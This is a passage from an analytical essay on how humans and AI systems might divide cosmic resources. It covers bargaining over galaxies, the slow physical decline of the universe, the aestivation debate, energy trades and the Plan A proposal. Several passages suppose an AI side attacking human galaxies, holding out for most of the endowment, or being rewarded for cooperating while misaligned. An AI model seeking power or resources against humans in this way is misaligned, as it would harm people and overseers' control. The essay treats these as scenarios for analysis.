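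Even a partial trade can weaken the motive for war. Suppose humans could, without sacrificing anything, run their galaxies so that the AI side valued each one half as much as a galaxy of its own, and would stop doing so if it attacked them. The AI side would then lose only half a galaxy's worth of value for each galaxy it conceded. In the case where war destroys 2% of a fixed stock, the most it would concede would rise from 3% to 6%. If it valued the human galaxies at 90% of its own, it would concede up to 30%. This calculation isn't Forethought's, and such easy compromises may not exist, but it suggests that compatible values can partly replace growth as a reason to avoid war.

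Forethought sees much larger gains in moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides them. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilizations, which everybody values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all switch together, each gets a million galaxies of happy civilizations instead of one galaxy of simulations, which is a thousand times better by their own values.

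The gain depends on the number of owners. If humans negotiated as one bloc and AI systems as another, switching to the shared good would give each side two units of it for every unit of its own good that it gave up. The switch would be worthwhile only if each side valued a unit of the shared good more than half as much as a unit of its own. Two blocs with very different goals are unlikely to have a shared good that they both value that much. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, as long as some government can tax people to fund what they jointly want. Without one, each owner would rather let the others fund it, and an advanced mind might even change its own values so that it no longer wanted the shared good. Cooperation could also make it easier to threaten a group with something that all its members hate.

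Two sides don't need shared values to avoid waste. If each spends 10% of its holdings guarding against the other, cutting this to 1% would leave both with 10% more to use. On Ord's figures, a civilization that has settled half of its reachable galaxies would need about a billion years of expansion to gain as much. But neither side can safely cut its defences unless it can check that the other has done the same.

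## What happens to the shares when the resources run down?

Galaxies hold a finite stock of fuel that nobody can replenish. Once a civilization has claimed every galaxy within reach, the number it holds stays the same, but the usable energy in them very slowly declines. A party that keeps the same share therefore ends up with less.

### From red dwarfs to black holes

*A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1997) gives dates for this decline. Its calculations leave out life, so the dates assume that nobody interferes.

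| Time in years | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10¹² to 10¹³ | Galaxies run short of the gas that forms new stars |
| 10¹⁴ | Ordinary star formation ends and the last red dwarfs burn out |
| 10¹⁵ to 10²³ | Brown dwarfs, objects too light to shine as stars, occasionally collide and make a new star |
| 10¹⁹ | Most dead stars have escaped from their galaxies, and 1% to 10% of each galaxy has fallen into its central black hole |
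| 10³⁷ | Protons decay, if they decay at all, and the remaining dead stars dissolve |
| 10⁶⁵ to 10¹⁰⁰ | Black holes evaporate |

The early steps rest on well-tested physics. Astronomers understand how stars burn hydrogen, although no one has seen a red dwarf, the smallest and dimmest kind of star, grow old, because the universe is far too young. The escape of dead stars follows from ordinary gravity, but its date is a rough estimate.

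Proton decay is much less certain. Some theories predict it, but no experiment has detected it. Adams and Laughlin used a proton lifetime of 10³⁷ years, chosen from a range of 10³² to 10⁴⁹ years for the simplest kind of decay. Other kinds could take up to 10²⁰⁰ years. In *Time Without End* (1979), Dyson assumed that protons never decay and estimated that ordinary matter would then take 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years to turn into iron. Most physicists expect black holes to evaporate, because Stephen Hawking derived the effect from established theories, but nobody has observed it.

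For a long time the decline would hardly show. Red dwarfs brighten as they age, so Adams and Laughlin expect our galaxy to be roughly as bright in a trillion years as a large galaxy is today. Much later, natural sources of energy would become tiny. If a dead star with the Sun's mass turned into radiation evenly over 10³⁷ years, it would give off less than 600 watts, which is less than most toasters use. Owners with mature technology could take stars apart and use the fuel when they liked, but the fuel would still be finite.

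Stars also run down at very different speeds. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass gives about a thousandth of the light and lasts about a thousand times as long. Suppose one party takes a Sun-like star and another takes a thousand of these dwarfs. Both have the same amount of light today, but the first party's star dies after ten billion years, while the dwarfs eventually yield about a thousand times as much energy. If the parties divided the stars by present brightness, their relative strength would shift greatly even if no one broke the agreement.

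### Galaxy groups become islands

Long before the stars go out, most of them will be out of reach of each other's owners. Gravity weakens with distance, while the outward push of dark energy grows with it, so any object can hold on to its surroundings only within a certain radius. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, calculated this radius. For a body that now moves with the general expansion, a mass of $M$ suns can hold it at a distance of $r$ million light-years only if

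$$\frac{M}{10^{12}} > 3\left(\frac{r}{3.26}\right)^3$$

The Milky Way has the mass of about a trillion suns, and its gravity can hold bodies out to 2.3 million light-years. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is about 52 million light-years away. It would need the mass of some 12,000 trillion suns to hold us at that distance, and it has at most 100 trillion.

Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated how the structure around us will evolve if dark energy stays constant. Large structures stop forming within about 30 billion years. Virgo crosses our event horizon in about 88 billion years, and eventually the only large galaxy left within it is the one that forms when the Milky Way and Andromeda merge. *The Asymptotic Structure of Space-Time* estimates that a group like ours becomes effectively isolated in 180 billion years. On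 either estimate, isolation comes within the first 0.2% of the era of stars.

Isolation ends trade and war between groups in two stages. By then, distances between groups double about every 12 billion years. If a light signal leaves when its target is more than halfway to the horizon, the target will have passed the horizon by the time the signal arrives, and no reply can come back. Messages sent to Virgo more than about 76 billion years from now will therefore get no reply, and those sent more than about 88 billion years from now will never arrive.

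During those 12 billion years, an attack could reach its target but retaliation could not reach the attacker's home. Slower fleets would have the same window, but earlier. The defenders could still threaten to destroy what they own. The attacker could never bring anything back, so only a party that cared how distant matter was used would have a reason to attack. An AI system with linear preferences might be such a party. None of these astronomers discusses war, and the window for attack is an inference from the geometry.

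Once isolation is complete, whether humans and AI systems can still harm each other depends on how they divided the groups. If each group belongs entirely to one side, neither side can ever harm the other again. If they share a group, they remain neighbours throughout the decline and can't trade with anyone else or leave.

### Moving stars before they are out of reach

Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes that a civilization could bring distant stars home while there is still time. It would surround each star with collectors and use the star's own light to push it towards "the center of the civilization", where gravity would hold it. If a fraction $\eta$ of the light goes into motion, a star of mass $M$ and luminosity $L$ reaches the speed

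$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\eta L\,\Delta t}{M}}$$

after a time $\Delta t$. For the Sun, with $\eta$ equal to 1, this is 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years. Mirrors that simply reflected the light in one direction would give less than a hundredth of that, so the civilization would also have to throw off some of the star's matter as propellant. Hooper leaves the engineering to the civilization.

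Very light stars produce too little power to overcome the expansion of space, and heavy ones burn out on the way, so the best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. If the civilization started now and could travel at 10% of light speed, it could collect some stars from as far as 212 million light-years away. Hooper estimates that, 30 billion years from now, the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours) would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise.

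Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, objects that nobody knows how to move stars and that Sun-like ones shine for only about ten billion years. Loeb would rather move the civilization to a cluster such as Virgo, where gravity already holds together the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways. Such a cluster includes many small stars that will shine for up to ten trillion years. Travellers would need to exceed 1% of light speed to cover a hundred million light-years within the present age of the universe. Moving the civilization would be much easier than moving stars, but it would not increase the total supply.

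Hooper's plan may reduce the total supply. Even if space weren't expanding, a new Sun-like star would need more than five billion years to cover a hundred million light-years, so it would spend over half its life powering the journey. The plan makes sense for stars that nobody else will use. But every group has its own horizon, and a star that the Milky Way can no longer reach is still accessible to anyone who lives near it. If colonists already live there, the plan takes their fuel, burns much of it on the way and gives the rest to the centre. Scientific American's *How Will Our Species Survive in an Ever-Expanding Universe?* describes the idea as a raid on other galaxies.

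Gathering stars mainly benefits parties that want power in one place or want to keep many minds close enough to talk. A party that only wants as many happy lives as possible could send colonists and leave the stars where they are. The volume within 212 million light-years is only about two millionths of the affectable universe.

Moving to a cluster could cause conflict if somebody already lives there. Loeb calls civilizations born in clusters lucky and hopes that newcomers would share technology with them, but the newcomers would be coming to use fuel that the natives might consider theirs. Clusters also never break up, so their inhabitants can keep trading and fighting after everyone else is isolated. A weak civilization that feared its neighbours might do better in a small galaxy group of its own.

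### Could a finite stock last for ever?

If a small stock could support life indefinitely, its owner would have little reason to fight for a larger one. Dyson argued in 1979 that it could, provided that consciousness depends on the structure of a mind and not on what it is made of. He assumed that a mind copied into a colder form would have the same experiences, only more slowly. At half the temperature it would think at half the speed and use a quarter of the power. Each moment of experience therefore costs an energy of

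$$E = kQ\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy, and $Q$ is the amount of information the mind has to process per moment.

Slowing down isn't enough, because a very cold body can't radiate its waste heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind wakes for shorter and shorter fractions of the time, but its radiator keeps working while it sleeps. If the temperature and the waking fraction both fall as $t^{-\alpha}$, then

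$$\text{experienced time} \propto \int t^{-2\alpha}\,dt \qquad\qquad \text{energy used} \propto \int t^{-3\alpha}\,dt$$

The first integral is infinite when $\alpha$ is at most 1/2, and the second is finite when $\alpha$ is greater than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8. On his figures, a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which is a few hours of the Sun's output. Even a tiny share of the endowment would then sustain a society forever, and a bigger share would only allow a larger or more complex one.

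Dyson was writing before astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that constant dark energy fills space with faint radiation at a fixed temperature. From their formula this is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A mind can't stay colder than that without spending energy on refrigeration, so each moment has a minimum price, and a stock of energy $S$ buys at most

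$$\frac{S}{kQ\theta_{\min}}$$

moments. This number can be enormous, but it is finite and proportional to the stock. If Dyson is right, a party that wants to live as long as possible is satisfied with very little. If Krauss and Starkman are right, shares of energy are also shares of remaining life.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that hibernation would fail in any expanding universe. The sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will break sooner or later, with nobody awake to repair it. A mind with finite memory has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasing them uses energy. A finite system also has a finite number of states, so eventually it could only repeat itself. Dyson had foreseen the memory problem and suggested storing information in quantities that can be measured ever more finely, such as the angle between two stars as they drift apart. In an accelerating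 universe, though, those stars would eventually disappear from view.

The argument from a minimum temperature is the strongest of these, but it depends on dark energy staying constant. If dark energy fades, the minimum falls too. The other objections would remain, but they are less certain because they treat consciousness as a kind of computation. Krauss and Starkman concede that their limits allow for more than 10⁵⁰ years and may be of more philosophical than practical interest. With that much time left, most parties would probably be more concerned about their neighbours than about these limits.

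### Who owns the fuel

How fast a stock runs down depends on who may draw on it. Economists study this with models of fishing, and a version in which the fish don't reproduce fits a universe whose fuel isn't replenished. Suppose a party's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it uses in each period, and it values the next period 90% as much as this one. A sole owner then does best by using 10% of the remaining stock each period.

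Now let two such parties draw on the same stock, with no agreement between them. Whatever one leaves for later, the other will partly use, so saving is worth less to both. With a discount factor $\delta$ and $n$ parties, each uses a fraction

$$\frac{1-\delta}{n-(n-1)\delta}$$

of the stock per period. For two parties this is 9.1% each, or 18% between them.

| Arrangement | Used per period | Left after 20 periods |
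|---|---|---|
| One owner, or two with secure halves | 10% | 12% |
| Two owners, each with a 5% chance per period of losing its savings to a rival | 14.5% | 4% |
| Two parties with a common stock | 18% | 2% |
| Ten parties with a common stock | 53% | almost nothing |

The parties in this example are no greedier than the sole owner. The waste comes entirely from the lack of secure ownership, and it gets worse as the number of parties grows. The second row shows that private property doesn't help much if its owners expect to lose it. Stars with undisputed owners wouldn't be a common stock, but the gas between them or the black hole at a galaxy's centre might be.

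The waste also gives the parties something to bargain over. In this model, each would be as well off with a secure 39% of the stock as with open access to all of it. Two such shares add up to 77%, leaving 23% as the gain from dividing the stock. Earlier, patient parties with linear preferences had almost nothing to lose from a war that destroyed little. Here the bargaining range is sizeable even without a war, as long as both sides can trust the division.

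Shares can change even when ownership is secure. Suppose two parties each own half the fuel, and one uses 1% of its remaining stock every million years while the other uses 2%. After a hundred million years, the slower user owns 73% of what is left. It has taken nothing from the other party, which may still be tempted to take some of its fuel.

### A decline that everyone can foresee

The wars in the African rainfall studies followed falls in income of several percent within a year or two. By contrast, if starlight halved over ten trillion years, it would fall by less than one part in a hundred billion per century. The decline would also shrink the prize for winning a war as much as it shrank current income, whereas a drought mainly reduces current income. Powell's argument about shifting power applies only to large, rapid shifts, and slow change leaves time to compensate a party whose stars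 are dying faster than its rival's. So the evidence on economic shocks gives little reason to fear the decline itself.

The decline would still include sudden moments, such as the last date for reaching another group or the end of a party's last usable star. A mind needs a minimum amount of energy to stay conscious, so a party close to that minimum could die from a loss that its richer neighbours would barely notice. Everyone could predict these moments billions of years ahead, but a party that knows when it will run out may decide to fight while it still can.

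Decline also weakens what seemed to be humans' best protection, that the AI side would be content with one galaxy in 100. If each galaxy's remaining energy falls to a hundredth of what it was, the AI side needs all 100 to live as it did before. A far-sighted party would therefore ask for more galaxies at the start. How many more depends on how long it wants its comfort to last. If it wants the same comfortable income for ever and cares about every future year equally, then on Krauss and Starkman's account no finite share is enough, even though it needs little in any one year.

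## Is it worth saving energy for a colder universe, and who would guard it?

A party that expects to run short of energy can save some. According to one physical argument, the saved energy would also go much further, because computing takes less energy as the universe cools. A patient party would then have good reason to leave nearly everything it owns untouched for hundreds of billions of years, possibly next to neighbours who don't want to wait.

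### What it costs to erase a bit

A memory cell in a computer holds a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, removes some uncertainty from the computer, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't let that uncertainty, or entropy, simply disappear. It has to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, gives the least energy this takes:

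$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature of whatever receives the heat, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) puts the energy required at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. It falls to 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at the temperature of the cosmic background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now just under 3 degrees above absolute zero (3 K). Refrigerating the computer doesn't help, because the heat still ends up in the warmer surroundings, and their temperature determines the energy required.

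In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Sandberg explains that flipping a bit uses no energy in principle because it erases nothing, and flipping it again restores the original. A gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 does lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Engineers could in theory build computers that never lose information this way. But errors occur in any real machine, and correcting them means erasing bits, so any civilization that computes for long enough must use energy to erase them.

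### The case for sleeping

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used Landauer's limit to suggest why nobody has seen any aliens. The oldest civilizations may have taken the territory they want and begun aestivation, which means staying dormant and storing energy until the universe is colder, in order to compute more with it. (Zoologists use the word for animals that sleep through a hot summer.)

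The background radiation cools as space expands, and its temperature will eventually halve about every 12 billion years. Dark energy keeps it from falling below about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Reaching that minimum takes about a hundred halvings, and Sandberg and colleagues estimate it will happen 1.4 trillion years from now. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, saved until then, would power more computation than burning the entire observable universe now.

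No civilization could gain the whole factor in practice, because computing gives off heat and keeps the computer warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues calculate the working temperature for a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies, depending on how fast it uses up its ordinary matter. The last column divides today's sky temperature, 3 K, by each working temperature.

| Pace of spending | Working temperature | Gain over computing at 3 K |
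|---|---|---|
| Everything before protons decay, if they last 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 400,000 |
| A pace they call more realistic | 10⁻⁸ K | 300 million |
| As slowly as possible | Near 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10³⁰ |

In the last row, the civilization must pause for 10¹⁷ years after each erased bit while the heat drains away. The middle row takes 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, which may be longer than protons last. If a gain of several hundred thousand is real, it would still be an excellent reason to wait.

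Sandberg and colleagues also assume that almost any goal, from happiness to knowledge, requires information processing, so more computation is better for nearly everyone. They expect mature civilizations to care about the distant future because they have dealt with most threats to their survival and have little left to learn from the present universe. An impatient mind could pause itself, so that a trillion years felt like an instant. They concede that the argument fails if someone can turn energy into value without computing. They also treat each civilization as a single actor that has solved its internal disputes and can hold its territory, which might not be true of humans and AI systems.

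Sandberg and colleagues argue that most of the losses from waiting would be surprisingly small. Stars radiate away so little of their mass that a civilization able to convert all matter into energy could let them burn. About 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars gets locked up in black holes. Collisions between galaxies fling some material away, but steering a galaxy clear of one would use up practically all its ordinary matter, unless dark matter can serve as fuel. The expansion of space would carry far more matter out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that colonists who shipped distant matter home could give a supercluster some 2,700 times its original mass, but that over 90% of the reachable matter would still be lost. A civilization would therefore have to collect a lot of matter before going dormant.

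### One bit of order for one bit of error

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) argues that the physics doesn't support waiting. Charles Bennett, one of the founders of the physics of computation, wrote it with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, and Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly.

They accept Landauer's limit but argue that erasure uses up negentropy, not energy. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could hold with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky. The formula $kT\ln 2$ gives the energy needed per bit only if the entropy has to leave as heat into surroundings at temperature $T$. Colder surroundings need less heat to take up the same entropy, so waiting seems to save energy.

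But the universe today is full of things that could take up entropy instead. Suppose a civilization owns two blocks of equal heat capacity $C$, one at a high temperature $T_1$ and one at a low temperature $T_2$. It runs an engine on the heat that flows between them, and uses the engine's work to clear its memory and push the entropy into the colder block. It can continue until both blocks reach the average temperature $T_m$, and by then it has erased

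$$N = \frac{C}{k\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{T_m^2}{T_1T_2}$$

bits. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in this formula, so the civilization gets the same number of erasures today as in a trillion years. Stars and the cold matter around them are much the same as the two blocks on a larger scale. As Hanson puts it in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, there is no "penalty for early withdrawal". Bennett and colleagues say the original argument went wrong by imagining a store that could supply a large but finite amount of work and absorb almost no entropy.

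They do find a case in which waiting pays. Once all of a civilization's matter has reached a single temperature $T_R$, the only difference left to exploit is between that matter and the sky. The number of erasures is then

$$N = \frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k\ln 2}$$

where $x$ is $T_R$ divided by the temperature of the sky. For matter at 300 K, the bracket comes to 94 with the sky at 3 K and to almost 100,000 with the sky at 0.003 K. A civilization that starts at 3 K and keeps running the engine as the sky cools gets hardly more than the 94, because its matter cools along with the sky and each further small drop yields next to nothing.

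Even this civilization doesn't have to wait if it can get more matter. It can build an insulated box around some of the cold background radiation and move entropy into that radiation. Since it controls the box, it can take the entropy out later and dump it when the sky is colder. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting is worthwhile only for a civilization that controls all accessible matter and has already let all of it reach the same temperature. Until then, the cooling of the sky is one more reason to seize as much of the universe as possible, including parts that are cold and inert.

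At saturation, there would be no unclaimed matter left. But the stars would go on burning for trillions of years, so the matter would still be far from a single temperature. If this reading of the rebuttal is right, even after growth ends, nobody has a reason to sleep until the fuel is nearly gone.

### What is left of the case for saving

Sandberg and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. In their paper, they mentioned that a civilization could erase information by using up something other than energy, such as a store of aligned atomic spins. They thought that making such a store would take work unless nature supplied one, and the rebuttal's answer is, in effect, that nature has supplied plenty. In the 2024 interview, Sandberg noted that a blank memory can absorb unwanted bits without using energy until it fills up, which fits the rebuttal well, though he wasn't answering it.

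Recent papers use parts of both views. *Slysh haloes* (2026) still recommends cold computing because a joule can erase thirty times as many bits at 10 K as at room temperature. This is correct for a machine that must shed its entropy as heat. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* allows a civilization to put entropy into a stock of orderly matter instead, as Bennett and colleagues do.

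The rebuttal is convincing on its main point, but it has limits. Bennett and colleagues treat the background radiation as an infinite sink, as Sandberg and colleagues do, and warn that a more realistic model might undermine both arguments. They claim that a civilization can do a great deal of its computing today, though not all of it, without reducing what it can do later, as long as it doesn't dump its entropy into the sky while the sky is still warm. Patient and impatient parties would then have less to quarrel about than the original argument implied. The patient party could let its neighbours compute as early as they liked, and would object only if they wasted shared resources by dumping entropy too early. This is an inference from the physics and appears in neither paper.

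Computing slowly is one kind of saving that still makes sense. Bennett and colleagues point out that the entropy each operation produces is inversely proportional to the time it takes, so running at half speed halves the entropy per operation. But a slow computer needs more time, so it should start soon.

The other is to avoid letting stars burn unused, since nobody can gather starlight once it has spread through empty space. How much this matters depends on technology. A civilization that can convert all matter into energy loses less than 0.1% this way, but one that relies on fusion loses much of the energy it could ever have used. In an online discussion of the aestivation paper, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one participant pointed out that sleepers would still want to round up stray stars and collect dust. Another argued that even a tiny fractional loss is enormous in absolute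 terms, so a careful saver ought to be busy and visible.

### Guarding the stock

Saving energy is also a political problem, because a party that saves has to keep its stock from anyone who would rather use it now. Applying this to humans and AI systems is again an inference. On Sandberg and colleagues' figures, the number of bits a joule can erase grows by only about one part in 20 billion a year. An owner that wants as much computation as possible should therefore wait only if the yearly chance of losing the stock is below about one in 20 billion. Theft would be no less likely if the owner paused its mind to make the wait feel short.

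A guard needn't use much energy. A force that used 12 terawatts, Murphy's figure for world energy use, for 1.4 trillion years would consume about 5 × 10³² joules, or three parts in a thousand trillion of the energy in the Sun's mass. Sandberg and colleagues expect machines to do the guarding. They note that a system that keeps adding spare copies, at an ever slower rate, has some chance of lasting forever, which partly answers the worry that a sleeper's alarm clock must eventually break.

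But a guard has to be strong compared with the thieves, who may be arming. Hanson thinks defence would require a civilization to stay substantially active, which weakens the case for sleeping. A participant in the online discussion went further and argued that whoever uses matter and energy will outgrow whoever leaves them alone. That seems right while there is free territory. Once all territory is claimed, the users can't grow without taking from the savers, so the outcome depends on whether the savers can defend what they have.

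Sandberg and colleagues mention an argument that favours defenders: they have all their resources at hand, while an attacker has to haul its weapons across space. But an attacker with territory all around can call in forces from an ever wider area, and those forces grow with the square of the time it has been calling. They leave open which effect is stronger, since that depends on how fast each side's resources and its use of them grow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg says distance mainly protects those who can keep moving. A star-sized store of fuel can't dodge an attack, though a thief would want it intact and so couldn't simply blow it up.

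The expansion of space would eventually remove much of the need for guards. If galaxy groups become isolated after about 180 billion years, a party that has a group to itself faces outside thieves for only the first eighth of a 1.4-trillion-year wait. A party that shares its group could face theft by its neighbors throughout. Sandberg and colleagues expect guards to keep out strangers and to stop members of their own civilization from using energy early. If humans and AI systems shared a group, one side's machines could end up deciding when the other side may use its own energy. Neither side seems likely to accept this without a say in how local guardians are built.

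In the same interview, Sandberg wonders whether anyone could make a contract to be woken in a trillion years and be fairly certain the other party would keep it. A saver that relies on others to guard its stock needs that sort of contract.

### A trade between early and late

Differences in patience can also let both sides gain from a trade. Suppose energy arrives in two flows, 50 units early and 50 units late, and humans and the AI side each own half of both. Humans value a late unit at a tenth of an early one, while the AI side values it at ten times an early one. Humans therefore value their share at 25 + 0.1 × 25 = 27.5 early units, and the AI side values its share at 25 + 10 × 25 = 275. If humans take the whole early flow and the AI side takes the whole late one, these values nearly double, to 50 and 500.

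| Arrangement | Human value | AI side's value |
|---|---|---|
| Each side uses its half of both flows | 27.5 | 275 |
| They swap, and both keep the deal | 50 | 500 |
| They swap, but humans then keep their half of the late flow | 52.5 | 250 |
| They swap, but humans then take the whole late flow | 55 | 0 |
| No swap, but each side has a stock of 50 that it can use at any time | 50 | 500 |
| No swap, but each side can store its half of the early flow for free | 27.5 | 500 |

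The gain from trade disappears in the fifth row. If the energy is a stock, like unburned hydrogen, humans can spend their share at once and the AI side can save its own, so neither needs to trade. Starlight arrives over time, so free storage helps only the AI side, which can save early energy for later. Humans still can't use energy before it arrives.

The AI side takes nearly all the risk in a swap because it gives up its early energy first. Without storage, the swap is worthwhile for the AI side if humans are more than 10% likely to honor the deal, assuming the worst they would do is keep their own half of the late flow. If they might take everything, that likelihood has to be above 55%.

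Early on, humans would see little reason to cheat, since cheating adds only 2.5 or 5 to their 50. But if they discount late energy because it lies far in the future, they will value it fully once the late period arrives. By then they will have used up their own supply, and the 25 units they signed away will be worth 25 to them rather than 2.5. Their descendants might also object that they never agreed to the deal.

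If the AI side can store energy for free, it can reach 500 without trusting anyone. It might still lend humans early energy in return for their 25 late units, but if it thought there was a 50% chance of repayment, it would lend at most 12.5 units. Humans would gain from any loan above 2.5 units. In this example, a reputation for keeping promises is worth more to humans than to the AI side, because it affects how much they can borrow.

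The AI side's weight of ten also needs a reason. If it comes from the belief that computing takes less energy in a colder universe, the rebuttal removes most of it. An AI side that valued early and late energy equally would get 50 with or without the swap, so it would bear all the risk while humans got all the gain. It would want to keep some of its early energy to compensate for that risk.

The two sides could rely less on promises by dividing the stars themselves instead of the energy they give off. Humans could own bright, short-lived stars and the AI side could own red dwarfs, so each would hold its property from the start. But when the bright stars died, humans would have no fuel and their neighbours would still have nearly all of theirs.

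## Should cosmic resources be divided early and for good?

Dividing the stars would free humans and AI systems from relying on each other's promises about energy, but they would still have to choose when to do it. Decades before the first probe leaves, they could sign a binding allocation, an advance agreement on how to divide future resources that is hard to reopen. They would not yet know for certain which side would be powerful, but they would also know little about the galaxies.

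### Before anyone knows who will be strong

Suppose a party expects to end up with either 99% of the endowment or 1%, and thinks the two equally likely. If each doubling of its holdings is worth the same to it, the certain share $s$ that it likes exactly as much as this gamble is given by

$$\ln s = \tfrac12\ln 0.99 + \tfrac12\ln 0.01$$

so $s = \sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01}$, or about 10%. The party would accept any guaranteed share above that. A party with linear preferences cares only about the average and would need 50%. Once a party knows that it will be the strong one, it wants 99% whatever its preferences.

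If both sides have logarithmic preferences and face the same even odds, each will accept 10%, and every division between 10–90 and 90–10 is better for both than waiting to see who wins. As they learn who is ahead, there is less room for a deal:

| Chance that the first side will be the strong one | Least the first side accepts | Least the second side accepts | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 80 points |
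| 70% | 25% | 4% | 71 points |
| 90% | 63% | 1.6% | 36 points |
| 99% | 95% | 1.0% | 4 points |
| 100% | 99% | 1% | none |

The parties still have a good deal of room for agreement when one side is the clear favourite to win, but most of that room disappears as the last doubts about the outcome are resolved. So they can delay signing, but not until the outcome is certain.

If both sides have linear preferences, there is never any room to bargain in this example, because their minimum shares always add up to 100%. There is room if even one side fears the bad outcome. At even odds, humans with logarithmic preferences would accept 10% and an AI side with linear preferences would accept 50%, which leaves 40% to bargain over. The AI side would know that the humans feared the bad outcome and could hold out for nearly 90%.

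Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn make a more general case for early sharing in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They point out that people are still behind a "veil of ignorance" about who will gain from superintelligence, which should make it easier to agree on fair principles. They also argue that everyone should benefit from the technology because everyone bears its risk, and that the gains could be so large that a tiny fraction of them would satisfy a great many people.

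Some parties can already partly predict how they would fare without an early agreement. A country that is behind in AI has more reason to want a guaranteed share than the leader does. The AI systems that may eventually hold most of the power don't exist yet, so uncertainty about their prospects can't motivate them to agree. In an early agreement, humans would decide among themselves what to offer those systems.

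### Plan A and its galaxies

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI research together and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

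The scenario covers the division of space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team kept this material out of the main text in case a discussion of which auction to use for galaxies put off policymakers in Washington. A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum suspected that policymakers would find much of the rest too outlandish as well.

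The terms below come from readers who describe or quote the epilogue and the supplement, mainly in a critical essay, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*:

- Everyone receives claims to space resources. A reader in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement put one person's share at a ten-billionth of the total, which is about two galaxies on Ord's count.
- People can sell their claims, including for assets on Earth, so the rich of the 2030s end up with a large part of the universe. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, and describes it as somewhat paternalistic.
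- One version sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically.
- Another releases resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.
- Slavery and torture are banned everywhere.

These readers don't explain how the auctions would work alongside the personal claims, and none of them mentions giving galaxies to AI systems. Plan A does offer rewards to misaligned AI systems that cooperate with humans. When a reader asked why aligned ones got nothing, someone who appears to be one of the authors replied that they should be rewarded too, partly because many systems would fall between aligned and misaligned, and that the details needed more research. The same reader noticed that in both of the scenario's examples the reward went to another agent rather than the AI system making the decision, which seems a weaker incentive.

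This gap is serious for bargaining between humans and AI systems. Plan A can leave it open because it assumes that by 2040 humans will have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want. An author replying in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a copy of the announcement and its comments, says that people should in practice hand most such questions to the AI systems, and that the epilogue only sketches what the answers might look like. If the AI systems have their own uses for galaxies, a division among humans would require them, as the strongest party, to respect a deal that gives them nothing.

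### Shares that nobody can sell

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* objects mainly to permanent inequality. The critic would consider the Plan A future very lucky, in the best 5% of outcomes, but thinks no one should call a permanent underclass acceptable, even a rich one. If lifespan scales with energy, someone with one galaxy dies about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. A commenter on the essay expected worse, because very rich owners would buy laws that let them take more. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, also finds something "weird and bad" in a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the cosmic endowment forever.

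The critic's first remedy is to give everyone a share and forbid them to transfer it. Nobody could sell it, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. The law already restricts some transfers this way. People can't sell their organs in most countries or sign away their Social Security payments in the United States, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery. The critic cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning about free resale. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and a few owners soon controlled much of the economy. The example is slightly misleading, because managers also took over their own firms, and some of the largest fortunes came from rigged auctions in 1995 that didn't involve vouchers.

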